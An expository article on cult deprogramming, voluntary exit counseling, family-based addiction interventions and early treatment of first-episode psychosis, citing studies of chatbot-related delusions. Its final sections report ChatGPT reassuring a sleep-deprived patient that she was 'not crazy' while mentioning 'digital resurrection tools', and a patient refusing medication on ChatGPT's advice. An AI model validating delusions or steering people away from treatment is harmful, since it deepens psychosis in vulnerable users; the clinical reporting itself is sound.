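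Dara arrived on the fifth day and was blunter than the others. She objected when Ken used the movement's vocabulary, even in jokes mocking it, and he became defensive. The team went through the work of Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had studied Chinese "thought reform" in the 1950s, and asked Ken for matching examples from his own life. Risa paid the fee in cash. Ken was due to fly the next morning to a rehabilitation center in Iowa, where he spent two weeks.

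Ken never went back to the movement. He helped with other deprogrammings for about a year, though the leader of one team said it sometimes felt as if they were deprogramming him again. Later he drove an ambulance and took up photography.

### Coding 1,938 statements

Dubrow-Eichel recorded 37.5 hours of talk, which he estimated to be 83% of the conversation. He transcribed 85 minutes of it: 20 from the beginning, 45 from around the cutting of the ponytail, and 20 from near the end. He divided the transcripts into 1,938 complete thoughts, 640 of them Ken's.

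Two coders assigned each thought to one category, based on whether the speaker was agreeing, disagreeing, giving information, asking a question, disclosing something personal, directing the listener, or asking him to consider a possibility. They also marked whether the speaker was citing the movement's doctrine and whether his attention was on the cult or elsewhere. Their agreement score was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

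Other raters scored Ken's speech in five-minute blocks on the Experiencing Scale, which psychotherapy researchers had developed. It runs from 1 to 7 and measures how deeply a person is examining his own experience.

| Measure | Beginning (day 1) | Turning point (day 2) | End (day 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken's share of all statements | 18% | 39% | 34% |
| Ken: giving information | 21% | 47% | 58% |
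| Ken: asking questions | 32% | 11% | 9% |
| Ken: personal disclosure | 29% | 28% | 15% |
| Ken: citing doctrine | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| Team: giving information | 71% | 57% | 49% |
| Team: asking questions | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| Team: personal disclosure | 6% | 12% | 33% |
| Ken's attention on the cult | 41% | 62% | 65% |
| Ken's shifts of attention | 45% | 35% | 21% |
| Ken's average Experiencing score | 1.49 | 1.96 | 1.56 |

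Information, personal disclosure and questions made up 82% of the sample, and information alone made up 55%. Only 18 of the 1,938 statements were disagreements. Dubrow-Eichel had expected more confrontation, because both supporters and critics had described it as central to deprogramming.

The low count makes the sessions look milder than they were, because the coders classed any impersonal fact or explanation as information. Reading Ken a list of his movement's crimes would count as information, however unwelcome. Still, the full narrative supports the general impression, since over five days the team attacked the movement constantly but Ken himself only occasionally, usually after they had come to like each other.

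Ken talked much more around the turning point, and for about ten minutes he made more statements than all the deprogrammers combined. His Experiencing score peaked at 5 just after he decided to cut the ponytail. By the fifth day it was almost back to where it had started, so the peak seems to reflect a moment of intense reflection rather than a lasting change in how he thought.

Ken cited doctrine more often as he lost his faith, the opposite of what Dubrow-Eichel had predicted. On the tapes, he seemed to bring up teachings so that the others would refute them. A family member who heard only the doctrine might have thought he was becoming more devout.

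The findings on attention are harder to interpret. Ken's attention shifted between the cult and other subjects less and less, and Dubrow-Eichel took this as a sign of better concentration and perhaps an altered state of consciousness. He had predicted the reverse. The deprogrammers' attention shifts also fell, from 39% to 8%, though they were presumably not coming out of a trance. By the fifth day, the group may simply have been keeping to one topic.

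### What a single success can show

The sample covers 3.8% of the recorded talk, and Dubrow-Eichel chose it for contrast. This is a sensible way to look for changes around a decision, but it omits most of the hours in which the decision formed. Some of the most important moments are also missing from the recording itself. Curt switched the recorder off when Ken first described illegal activities and during his private talks with his mother, and a neighbor's lawn mower drowned out much of the second afternoon.

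The statistical tests deserve little weight. They treat each statement as a separate piece of evidence, although the statements all came from the same few people answering one another. Dubrow-Eichel also calculated well over a hundred correlations from only 17 five-minute blocks. One of the stronger ones (0.67) linked the deprogrammers' directing remarks to deeper self-examination by Ken. A few results like that would turn up by chance, and this one could also mean the team gave more direction when Ken was already opening up.

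A larger problem is that Ken left the group and there is no comparable case in which the devotee went back, so we can't tell which parts of the conversation mattered. Friendly talk, personal stories and surprising documents might be just as common in failed deprogrammings. Dubrow-Eichel recognized that failures would be hard to study, because someone who returns to the group is unlikely to sign a release form.

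Ken may also have been unusually ready to leave. He had been secretly reading newspapers and taking warm showers, and he had sometimes hoped that a guru would disgrace himself so that he could justify leaving. "I kind of convinced myself," he told his mother. The study also can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the abduction. Dubrow-Eichel concedes that the abduction might have affected Ken so much that the conversation afterward hardly mattered.

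He had wanted a "typical" case. Six months earlier, he had watched the same team work with another devotee he calls Barry, who appeared to be psychotic. Once the team had established this, they stopped the deprogramming and tried to persuade Barry's parents that he needed a hospital. Excluding Barry was reasonable for a study of persuasion, but it means we can't learn from Ken's case how such a conversation affects someone with psychosis.

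Not every deprogramming was this friendly. Christianity Today's *And Now—Deprogramming of Christians Is Taking Place* describes two sisters, aged 21 and 18, who belonged to an Assembly of God church. Their mother had hired deprogrammers, and the sisters ended up in a guarded house near Detroit, where they were separated and forbidden to make phone calls.

Dubrow-Eichel disclosed that he had spent a week at a Unification Church seminary as a student and left badly shaken. He also disclosed that he ran a counseling network with colleagues who included a deprogrammer, and that he already knew Greg, Curt and Ken's mother. On the fourth night he drank and smoked with the team, ending nine months without cigarettes, and wrote that he had lost "a significant amount of professional distance." His judgment that the deprogrammers were honest and likable therefore deserves somewhat less weight. The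 quotations from the tapes are better evidence, and they include remarks that reflect badly on the team.

### What depended on being there for days

Some of the team's work, such as showing Ken the movement's internal documents or comparing translations, could have been done by letter, but much of the rest had to be done in person. Staying in the house cut him off from the temple and from other devotees, who might have explained away each new doubt. It also gave the team time, and they could see when he was too tired to follow an argument, send him to bed and return to it later. Curt saved his most damaging documents until Ken seemed ready to look at them. Several people took turns, so one could talk with Ken while others slept or ate, though on the first two nights he was still eager to go on when they were ready for bed.

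Being together also let Ken test his fears. He had expected a disaster during the deprogramming, perhaps a broken leg, but none came. He ate the garlic and, two days later, mushrooms, which the movement banned as an aphrodisiac. On the last day, he said the big moment for him had been hearing Greg insult Prabhupada and seeing that Greg did not "die on the spot." Dubrow-Eichel put more weight on the word "electricity," and the coded statements cannot show whose explanation was right.

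## How voluntary exit counseling works

Exit counseling is a voluntary, time-limited discussion that gives a member information to help them reconsider a group. Exit counselors kept much of what Curt's team did with Ken, including the documents, the former members and the long days of talk, but they did not post a guard at the door. Counselors were already describing this approach in print while others were still abducting people. *Counseling Cultists and Their Families* (1983), a collection edited by Schecter, has one chapter on "non-coercive exit counseling" and another by Steven Hassan, a former Unification Church member who became one of the field's best-known figures.

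The fullest account of a single case concerns Helen Larsen, an Australian in her early forties with three grown children. Her interest in New Age writing led her to a workshop in Sedona, Arizona, run by a small American group called Extra-Terrestrial Earth Mission. Its two leaders said beings from another dimension had taken over their bodies. Helen came home to Perth with a new name, Xanthe, and believed she had awakened to a higher self. In December 1992, she and Rick, her husband of 24 years, separated, and she moved in with another member in Melbourne, more than 2,000 miles away.

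The Larsens later wrote a book together, *Cult Encounter* (1997), which is the only firsthand account Kent and Szimhart know of that covers exit counseling from planning to recovery. Szimhart was one of the two counselors on the case, and the couple probably wouldn't have written the book together if they had stayed apart, so their story mainly shows how exit counseling goes when it works.

### From the first call to the invitation

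The process usually begins when a parent or spouse calls a counselor. Rick found his through Joe, another man in Perth whose wife was about to leave him for the same group. Joe had arranged for Szimhart and a colleague, Patrick Ryan, to fly from the United States in January 1993 and talk with his family for several days. Rick met them on that trip and began to plan.

A counselor first has to find out whether there is a problem. In 1993, David Clark, Carol Giambalvo, Michael Langone and two colleagues published a practical guide to exit counseling. They thought the most important question was how the person had changed since joining the group, because harmful changes are the family's ethical justification for stepping in. If the family can't point to any harm, the counseling should not go ahead.

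Langone (1985), in *Cult Involvement*, gives an example of a false alarm. A mother reads about a guru who preaches free love, remembers that her daughter Lisa has been attending a guru's meetings, and angrily accuses her that evening. But Lisa's guru advocates chastity, and she doesn't find him appealing. Langone preferred the term "reevaluation counseling" because "exit" assumes that the person ought to leave. He advised parents to consult the group's publications, its current members and their own child, as well as its critics.

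Helen had changed her name, her home and her marriage, so Rick's concern was easy to understand. But people also leave marriages without joining a group, so someone still had to judge whether the group had harmed her. Most of the evidence comes from the relatives who want the counseling, and the counselor earns much more if it goes ahead. The test is therefore less reliable than it sounds, though it should still catch cases like Lisa's.

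Counselors can also use the first conversations to ask about mental illness. Langone cited reports that between a third and a half of cult members had serious psychological difficulties before they joined. In a clinical handbook outlined by ICSA (formerly the American Family Foundation), the therapist William Goldberg recommends starting with the member's psychological and social history. A counselor who skips this may spend three days discussing doctrine with someone who is psychotic, as Curt's team thought the devotee Barry was.

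Next, the counselor spends two days or more preparing the family. They learn what the group teaches and how it recruits, so that they can understand the member's new vocabulary. They also learn to control their tempers. Langone describes a daughter, Rhonda, who defies her group's leader to visit her sick sister. Her father calls her an uncaring hypocrite as soon as she walks in, and she hurries back to the group. Langone also suggests asking a wary son or daughter whether they fear a deprogramming, and offering to meet in a restaurant if they do. This stage lasted weeks for the Larsens because the counselors flew home to regroup before returning to Melbourne.

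The family, rather than the counselor, then has to persuade the member to talk. Some members agree well in advance, while others hear about the meeting from their family only shortly before the counselors arrive. Helen agreed to speak with Szimhart and Ryan only after a tense and roundabout effort.

Some counselors have used covert approaches. Kent and Szimhart describe a counselor who "casually" meets the member at a party, strikes up a relationship and steers the conversation toward the group. They write that the member keeps control because he can end the discussion at any time. That control is limited, since he can't refuse counseling he doesn't know he is getting. If he discovers the deception, the group can also use it to argue against the counselor. By 1983, the leader of The Way International, a Christian group, was warning his followers that parents now tricked their children into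 talking to deprogrammers instead of abducting them.

### Three or four days of talk

The discussion usually takes three or four days. Counselors generally begin by presenting the member's involvement as a family problem and asking him to review information that may help everyone cope with it. They bring the group's internal documents, books, videos and press reports, and explain how groups in general influence people. Members tend to be defensive at first. Later they start asking questions, voice doubts they had suppressed and give their own examples, much as Ken did on his second day.

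The member can stop at any time. This protects him legally and ethically, and counselors think it also helps the conversation. A person used to taking orders gets to make a decision and see others respect it, and counselors hope to build on that experience. It also removes the grievance of being held against one's will, which made some deprogrammed members more resistant.

Helen went back to the group's house to sleep every night. Unlike Ken, she was still in touch with people who could explain away her doubts, and she could have skipped the talks any morning. She kept coming back, and eventually went home with her family. Her decision is therefore better evidence than Ken's that a conversation can change a member's mind without confinement, though we can't tell from one case how often it does.

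A former member often joins the team. He knows the group's vocabulary and history, so the current member can't dismiss him as an ignorant outsider. He can answer questions about whether the leader is really divine. He is also alive and well, which matters to someone who has heard that leaving brings illness or damnation. When a team can't find anyone from the same group, a related background may help. Szimhart had never belonged to Helen's group, but he had spent two years devoted to another New Age sect. However, former members may carry a grudge, and many have no clinical training. ICSA Today notes that exit counselors may refer people to mental health professionals when they see signs of psychological difficulty, but they have to be able to recognize those signs.

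If the member decides to stay, the team is supposed to accept it. If he decides to leave, the counselors tell him what to expect and may suggest one to three weeks at a rehabilitation center. Judy Safransky, who led the Cult Awareness Network's affiliate in Tampa Bay, agreed with Giambalvo in a 1991 *Book Review* of Giambalvo's booklet that follow-up is as important as the intervention. Safransky warned that people who don't get follow-up may feel considerable distress and regress. She also wanted former members to avoid contact with the group for a while. *How to get someone out of a cult*, by Newcombe, a scholar of religion with no stake in exit counseling, likewise recommends time, a safe place to think and, where possible, a professional counselor.

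### Whether to inform or to treat

Clark, Giambalvo, Langone and their coauthors saw the counselor's job as giving the member important information and letting the member decide what to do with it. They wanted to "invite" change, and they criticized Hassan for writing that he "effected" it. *Inviting versus Effecting Change* (2009), a blog post on the dispute, explains the distinction.

Hassan's view came from experience. In 1976, his family had him deprogrammed while he had a broken leg, and his father took away his crutches so he couldn't run. He then helped with other deprogrammings for about a year and found them traumatic. He also grew dissatisfied with ordinary exit counseling because, as he explained in Religioscope's interview *From deprogramming to strategic interaction* (2003), it worked only if the member would sit down and talk, and the large groups had learned to prevent that.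 Some told their members never to spend three days with their families. The leader of the International Churches of Christ held up Hassan's book and said it would be a sin to read it.

Hassan's Strategic Interaction Approach works mainly through the family. He typically spends two days with them, often with a former cult member present, and draws on family therapy, which doesn't treat one person as the whole problem. The family learns to rebuild trust and find out how the member sees the world before asking questions that might raise doubts. *Cult Deprogramming vs. Strategic Interactive Approach*, a page by Hassan's organization, Freedom of Mind, emphasizes letters, calls and visits, and describes a formal three-day intervention as something many families will never need.

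Hassan considers his treatment of phobias the most important part of the method. He believes groups deliberately instill them. By his account, Sun Myung Moon rented a New York cinema in 1974 to show members *The Exorcist*, then told them that this was what happened to people who left. Hassan first explains to the member how a phobia differs from a fear of real danger, and how people get over one. Then he describes phobias that other groups have instilled. He waits until after that to ask whether the member could leave his own group and be happy, and whether he would like to meet someone who has.

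Wikipedia's article *Steven Hassan* summarizes Langone's 1995 objection to an assumption behind this approach, that every member deep down wants to leave. Langone argued that a member may agree to talk only because his family asked him to. A counselor who thinks he knows what the member really wants can then steer him toward wanting to leave and mistake this for helping him grow. Steering him is harder to justify because he never asked for therapy.

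This objection is strong because Hassan distinguishes a "cult identity" from the person's authentic one. If a member says he is happy, his statement can always be dismissed as coming from the cult identity, so he has no way to show that he has made a free choice. But Hassan is right that information can't help someone who won't come to the meeting. His advice to families to stay close and shorten the time until the member reconsiders also fits the evidence that most members eventually leave.

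In practice, the two sides were closer than their arguments suggested. In his 1985 article, Langone accepted that parents might sometimes need "hidden agendas" and thought mild manipulation was justifiable when a group had impaired their child's judgment. Hassan said the decision belonged to the member. They still differ most clearly on whether a counselor may use psychological techniques on someone who hasn't agreed to them. Two other contributors to the ICSA handbook, Patricia Millar and Cristina Caparesi, avoid much of this problem by helping members and relatives understand each other without making departure the main goal.

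### Fees, ethics and critics

Around 2002, exit counselors commonly charged $500 to $750 a day each, sometimes plus expenses. A client told Szimhart of one who asked for $5,000 a day. In 1992, William Alnor and Ronald Enroth, two evangelical critics of cults, wrote that fees above $20,000 for a whole case were "not unusual." A year later, Langone and a colleague put the typical cost at $2,000 to $4,000.

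Alnor and Enroth looked into about 15 major exit counselors and thought only a few showed integrity and ethical concern. They criticized secrecy, poor credentials and weak follow-up, and said families paid in a panic. Some of their objections were religious. For example, they faulted evangelical counselors who thought it unethical to teach members correct biblical doctrine. Others in the field disputed their facts and methods, but the complaint about credentials was hard to answer because exit counselors didn't have to pass an examination.

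Four counselors, including Ryan from the Larsen case, tried to set some rules. Giambalvo, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Ethical Standards for Thought Reform Consultants*, used a new job title partly because people kept confusing exit counseling with deprogramming. Counselors who adopt the code agree, among other things, to:

- end the consultation immediately if anyone restrains the member or stops him from leaving, unless there is legal permission
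- use hypnosis and similar techniques only with fully informed consent
- give families a written schedule of fees, and neither pay nor accept money for referrals
- keep testimonials and misleading success rates out of their advertising

Under the code, the family is the client at first, but the member becomes the primary client once the intervention begins. Counselors must explain their purposes and goals to a client by the time the relationship begins. Read strictly, this rule seems to prohibit the casual meeting at a party, although the code doesn't explicitly ban covert approaches.

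Its main weakness is that it binds only those who choose to sign. Kent and Szimhart also point out that it doesn't direct counselors to call the police if they find someone locked up. Signers agreed not to refer families to counselors who hadn't signed, which cost non-signers business regardless of their expertise. Rick Ross, the deprogrammer in the Jason Scott case, objected to this policy. *Abusive Controlling Relationships*, published by Ross's Cult Education Institute, describes the succession of new job titles as a political response to deprogramming's bad reputation.

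Some outsiders, including the sociologist Anson Shupe in 2011, have questioned whether the new method is as voluntary as its practitioners believe. Members are free to leave, but Hassan himself described classical exit counseling as relatives making "demands with love," and a member who refuses may hurt people he cares about. This is still pressure, though it is ordinary in families and much milder than an abduction. Groups sometimes ignored the difference between exit counseling and deprogramming. By Szimhart's account, a Scientologist he couldn't identify obtained a restraining order during the Larsen trip, claiming that he and Ryan had come to deprogram her abusively. Ryan had to fly back to Sydney to contest it, and won.

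### What the outcome evidence amounts to

Very little evidence exists on how often exit counseling works, and there appear to be no controlled trials. In 2002, Kent and Szimhart called for systematic studies and acknowledged that researchers had only a very vague idea why some interventions succeed. Counselors kept their methods secret so that groups couldn't prepare members for them. There were also few counselors to study, and Kent and Szimhart thought that no more than half a dozen people in North America were doing the work full time.

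The evidence on how well exit counseling works is practitioners' opinion. The editor's preface to the ethics code states that by the mid-1980s it was clear to many people that exit counseling was at least as effective as deprogramming, but the only figure it gives is Langone's 63% for forced deprogramming. Hassan recalled 25 years later that about ten of the twelve deprogrammings he joined in 1976 and 1977 got the person out, but those were not exit counseling. Szimhart estimates that he worked on more than 300 cases, which could have made a useful study, but no one recorded the outcome of each.

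Even a careful count could mislead, because members who agree to three days of discussion are probably more open to leaving than those who refuse. A counselor who counts only completed interventions leaves out the families who never got that far, whose relatives may be the most attached to the group. A trial would have to assign families at random when they first call, then check a year later on every member, including those who never met the counselor.

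### A tested method for families of drinkers

Kent and Szimhart, as well as Hassan, compare exit counseling to the planned meetings at which relatives confront a drinker who refuses help. Psychologists have run trials comparing those meetings with a gentler approach called community reinforcement and family training, or CRAFT.

CRAFT therapists work with a drinker's relative and may not meet the drinker at first. *The Community Reinforcement Approach* (Meyers, Roozen and Smith, 2011) gives the example of a husband who likes watching television with his wife after dinner, usually when he has been drinking. The therapist first discusses the risk of violence with the wife. She then practices telling him, at breakfast, that she enjoys their evenings together but will join him only when he is sober. If he starts drinking, she politely leaves the room. Relatives also learn to avoid accidentally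 rewarding drinking, choose a good moment to suggest treatment, and look after their own lives, perhaps by going back to college.

*Engaging the unmotivated in treatment for alcohol problems* (Miller, Meyers and Tonigan, 1999) reports the main trial, which randomly assigned 130 relatives and partners of problem drinkers to one of three kinds of counseling, each with 12 hours of contact. The researchers followed the families for a year and completed 94% of the follow-up interviews.

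| What the relative was offered | Aim | Drinkers who entered treatment |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | Reward sobriety at home and invite the drinker into treatment | 64% |
| Johnson Institute intervention | Prepare a family meeting to confront the drinker | 30% |
| Al-Anon counseling | Involve the relative in a 12-step program | 13% |

The confrontational meeting did badly mainly because 70% of families decided not to hold it. Among those who did, 75% got the drinker into treatment. A practitioner who counted only completed meetings could honestly report a 75% success rate, even though the method worked for 30% of the families who were offered it. Practitioners' figures for exit counseling could be inflated in the same way, since its families also have to arrange a difficult meeting.

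In the trial, the relatives themselves improved about equally in all three groups. Comparing CRAFT with Al-Anon is a little unfair, because Al-Anon exists to help relatives cope and doesn't train them to persuade the drinker to enter treatment. Meyers also helped develop CRAFT, and researchers may get better results from a method they believe in.

Later results have varied more. Meyers and colleagues report that CRAFT brought about two-thirds of people into treatment across several studies, usually after four to six sessions with the relative. *Before, we ended up in conflicts, now we can provide support*, a study of parents who took part, gives a wider range of roughly 20% to 86%. In *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2022) tested CRAFT under ordinary conditions at 18 public treatment centers in Denmark. After three months,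 29% of the drinkers whose relatives attended sessions had entered treatment, compared with 15% of those whose relatives received only a self-help book.

That difference was not statistically significant. The results were compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large benefit, partly because only 60% of the relatives answered at three months. The Danish relatives also had six sessions rather than the 12 to 14 common in earlier studies, and the comparison group had a book on CRAFT. So the trial casts doubt on the 64% figure as a forecast for an ordinary clinic, but less on the basic idea. Hellum and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies, which found CRAFT about twice as effective as the alternatives at getting people into treatment.

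Hassan's letters, calls and visits resemble CRAFT more than a three-day intervention does, so the addiction trials of CRAFT give some indirect support to his emphasis on the family. They don't support his theory of a hidden authentic self, because CRAFT doesn't depend on it. The trials also measured whether someone entered treatment, which is a smaller step than giving up a belief or a community. A wife can reward her husband's sober evenings, but a family has fewer such chances with someone who believes in his group all day.

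## The RAISE trial and early care for a first psychotic episode

Among people who reach a psychiatrist, AI-reinforced delusions often appear in a first episode of psychosis, the first time someone has a psychotic illness. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville for words related to AI, using notes from December 2022 to April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to discard accidental matches, which left 73 people. For 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that had made psychosis worse. Seventeen of those 28 (61%) were in their first episode.

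The other 45 patients serve as a comparison. Twenty-eight had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 8 of them (29%) were in a first episode. The remaining 17 had used chatbots for ordinary things such as finding recipes, and 3 of them (18%) were in a first episode. So the 61% doesn't just reflect how common first episodes are among this hospital's psychotic patients. But the groups are small, and the patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis were about nine years younger than those with delusions about AI. Younger patients are more likely to be in a first episode, regardless of chatbot use.

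Most of the first-episode patients had already had some psychiatric care. Of the 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment and only 11 were past their first episode, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients must have been treated for some condition. The raters judged that chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3.

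The study depends on what clinicians wrote down. A doctor meeting a new patient probably asks more about daily habits than one who has treated the same patient for ten years, which would inflate the share of first episodes. The search also missed anyone with a delusion who never received a psychosis diagnosis. The 61% therefore describes psychiatric patients, and the share among all users in a spiral could be much lower. The 28 cases amount to 0.013% of the hospital's mental health patients, which is almost certainly an undercount. Neuroscience News reported that Danish researchers who screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients found 38 cases of harm and suspected that they had missed many more.

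### The parts of coordinated specialty care

Coordinated specialty care is team-based treatment for early psychosis. Outside the United States, it is usually called "early intervention services." The best-known American version, NAVIGATE, has four parts.

The first is medication. The team prescribes antipsychotics at low doses, mainly to limit side effects, and NAVIGATE gave prescribers a web-based tool to help them choose. But Salazar de Pablo, Guinart and colleagues (2024), in *Duration of Untreated Psychosis and Outcomes in First-Episode Psychosis*, cite analyses linking doses below the therapeutic range to more relapses.

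Patients also get individual therapy, which focuses on resilience, or coping with the illness and getting on with life. *Patterns of service use in a culturally adapted NAVIGATE program* (Hoter Ishay and Roe, 2025) looked at 142 patients in Israel and found that they used individual therapy more than any other part of the program, averaging 23 sessions. Relatives attend family education, where they learn about the illness and how to support the patient. A specialist helps the patient find a job or go back to school.

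The patient and the team decide together which parts of the treatment to use, and the staff meet weekly so the prescriber knows what the therapist and the family are seeing. Researchers know less about which parts matter most. *Comparing interventions for early psychosis*, an analysis of 37 trials, found that psychological treatment reduced symptoms such as withdrawal and lack of motivation after three months.

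### What RAISE found

The main American test of this care was part of a National Institute of Mental Health project called RAISE, for Recovery After an Initial Schizophrenia Episode. Kane and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Versus Usual Community Care for First-Episode Psychosis*, recruited 34 community clinics in 21 states and randomly assigned 17 to provide the NAVIGATE program and 17 to continue their usual care. The clinics enrolled 404 people aged 15 to 40, with an average age of 23. All had had only one psychotic episode and had taken antipsychotics for six months or less. For two years, interviewers assessed the patients by video without knowing which treatment each was getting.

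The main outcome was a 21-item quality-of-life scale that covers relationships, motivation, sense of purpose and everyday activities. NAVIGATE patients gained about 16 points, compared with about 10 for patients in usual care. The difference is an effect size of 0.31, or roughly a third of the spread in patients' starting scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

NAVIGATE patients also stayed in treatment longer, for a median of 23 months compared with 17, and their symptoms improved more. They made larger gains in work and school, though fewer of them had been in school at the start (16% versus 26%), so they had more room to improve. About a third of each group went into a psychiatric hospital during the two years. Kane and colleagues had expected a bigger difference and suspect that the usual-care clinics were better than average, since all had been eager to join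 the trial.

The benefit depended heavily on how long a person had been psychotic before treatment began. The median was 74 weeks.

| Advantage of NAVIGATE over usual care (effect size) | All patients | Untreated for 74 weeks or less | Untreated for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Symptoms | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The team's care added almost nothing to quality of life for people who had waited longer for treatment. This is a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't prove that the delay caused the smaller benefit. The researchers randomized clinics but couldn't randomize how long people waited, and those who reach treatment quickly may have a different kind of illness. For example, a sudden breakdown gets noticed sooner than a slow withdrawal and may respond better to intensive help.

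RAISE excluded people whose psychosis came with mania or severe depression, or resulted from drugs. Nine of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had one of these diagnoses, so the trial's results may not apply to about a third of similar patients. Several members of the research team earned money by training clinics to use NAVIGATE, although they say this began only after data collection ended.

### Later trials, and whether the gains last

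Pooled results from other trials mostly agree with RAISE. *Early interventions in mental health services* summarizes an analysis by Correll and colleagues of 10 trials with 2,176 patients. Those in early intervention services were 30% less likely to drop out of treatment and 26% less likely to be hospitalized. A Cochrane review found that 7% of patients left the specialist teams, compared with 15% who left usual care. According to *Neglecting the care of people with schizophrenia*, the reviewers had more confidence in this finding than in any other.

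The recovery figures in *A systematic review of specialized psychosocial and complex psychosocial interventions* are more striking but less reliable. At the end of treatment, 73% of the specialist teams' patients had recovered, compared with 52% in usual care, but the review notes that these figures come from two small trials with 194 patients in total. *Early Intervention Services Versus Treatment as Usual for First-Episode Psychosis* (Ghosh Dastidar, Guha and Zaman, 2026) pooled 20 trials and estimated that treating eight people with early intervention prevents one relapse. But the trials' results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to what any particular program will achieve.

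It is uncertain whether team-based early care reduces delusions more than usual care does. Correll's group found an effect size of 0.22 on delusions and hallucinations together. Salazar de Pablo and colleagues found 0.34, but their margin of error included zero. Patients in usual care also take antipsychotics, which probably explains why the advantage isn't clearer. The team mostly helps people stay in treatment and get back to work, school and friends. That could matter a good deal to someone who has been spending every evening with a chatbot.

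Denmark's OPUS trial tested how long the gains last. Between 1998 and 2000, it randomly assigned 547 people with a first episode to two years of team care or to standard treatment. Each OPUS staff member had about 10 patients, compared with 20 to 30 in standard care, and the team visited patients at home. After two years, the OPUS patients had milder symptoms, used fewer drugs and took lower doses of medication. Melau, Jeppesen and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *The effect of five years versus two years of specialised assertive intervention* that nearly all of this advantage had gone three years after the program ended. The exception was that fewer OPUS patients were living in institutions.

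Nordentoft (2023), in *Implementation of Early Intervention Services (OPUS) in Denmark*, reports no significant difference between the groups after 20 years in symptoms, functioning or deaths. Researchers could interview only 30% of the original participants, so they might have missed a modest lasting benefit. Two better years in a person's twenties are worth having even if the other group later catches up, but a two-year program doesn't guarantee lasting recovery. OPUS patients all had illnesses related to schizophrenia, and the outlook may be better for someone who has a single brief psychotic episode.

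### Why treatment starts late

A person who has lost insight sees no reason to consult a doctor about his beliefs, but he may agree to go for another reason. Shah and Morrin treated a man for mania that followed heavy drug use. He came to the emergency department voluntarily, with his partner and a friend. He thought his brain had been perfected, and the main problem he recognized was that he couldn't sleep.

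Families can also delay treatment. Salazar de Pablo and colleagues cite research in which treatment started later when relatives blamed puberty or ideology for the change. A project with a chatbot gives relatives another innocent explanation. Some families also fear stigma or forced treatment.

Others ask for help but don't get the right care, because the teacher, counselor or family doctor they turn to doesn't recognize early psychosis. American programs have tried to fix this by training those professionals to make referrals. Niendam, Loewy and colleagues (2018), in *A Technology-Enhanced Intervention to Reduce the Duration of Untreated Psychosis*, point to the long delays in RAISE, compared with an international target of 12 weeks, as a sign that training is not enough. They designed a trial that adds a short screening questionnaire.

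Public campaigns can shorten the delay before treatment while they are running. In Stavanger, Norway, a program called TIPS aimed information at the general public, schools and family doctors. The typical delay fell from 16 weeks to 5, but *Early intervention in schizophrenia* notes that the improvement disappeared when the campaign stopped.

Across 14 groups of patients, Salazar de Pablo and colleagues found that early detection and treatment efforts shortened the delay before treatment only slightly, with an effect size of 0.17. This result may hide some success, because a good detection campaign also finds people who have been ill for years and would otherwise never have come in, which raises the average delay. In one study, 15% of patients in the area with the campaign had been untreated for more than three years, compared with 3% elsewhere.

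It is harder to show that a shorter delay improves lives. Programs that cut the delay more also improved quality of life more, but the researchers found no such link for symptoms, remission or hospital stays. About half of the 33 studies were of weak quality. Finding people early can also appear to help when it doesn't, because they are less ill when they start treatment.

The largest drop in delay was accidental. *The anomalous effect of COVID-19 pandemic restrictions* reports that the median delay at a Connecticut clinic fell from 208 days to 56 in the early months of the pandemic, then rose to 154. Perhaps families stuck at home together noticed sooner that something was wrong. But the study had only 101 patients, and people with slower, milder illnesses may have stayed away from clinics.

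Many chatbot cases develop quickly compared with 74 weeks. A partner who becomes alarmed in the fifth week of a spiral still has time to get the person into treatment well within the 12-week target.

### Five patients and their chatbots

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, the woman in San Francisco who thought she could talk to her dead brother. She worked in medicine and understood how language models function. She was taking an antidepressant and methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). After 36 hours on call without sleep, she began using ChatGPT, then spent another sleepless night pressing it to "unlock" information about her brother. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy.

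Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking rapidly. Doctors stopped the stimulant, began to taper the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions resolved completely on the third, which she took along with a sedative when she needed it for sleep. She went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both earlier drugs. She also went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which she named Alfred. Three months after the first episode, following another stretch of poor sleep while traveling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. The same antipsychotic worked again, and she left the hospital after three days, planning to use ChatGPT only for work.

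Her medication, her sleep and her chatbot use had all changed by the time she relapsed, and one case can't show how much each contributed. ChatGPT was by then running on a newer model, which she found "much harder to manipulate." Pierre and colleagues note that the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, but they concluded from the logs that it had helped the delusions form in the first episode.

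Shah and Morrin's patient had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and had slept about five hours in six nights. He refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department, citing advice from ChatGPT, but agreed to take it after he was admitted. Staff also gave him sleeping pills and therapy, and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan, much as they might have limited noise or other stimulation. He improved over two weeks. During a later voluntary stay elsewhere, he stopped the antipsychotic and still recovered, which fits Shah and Morrin's view that the recreational drugs were the more likely cause.

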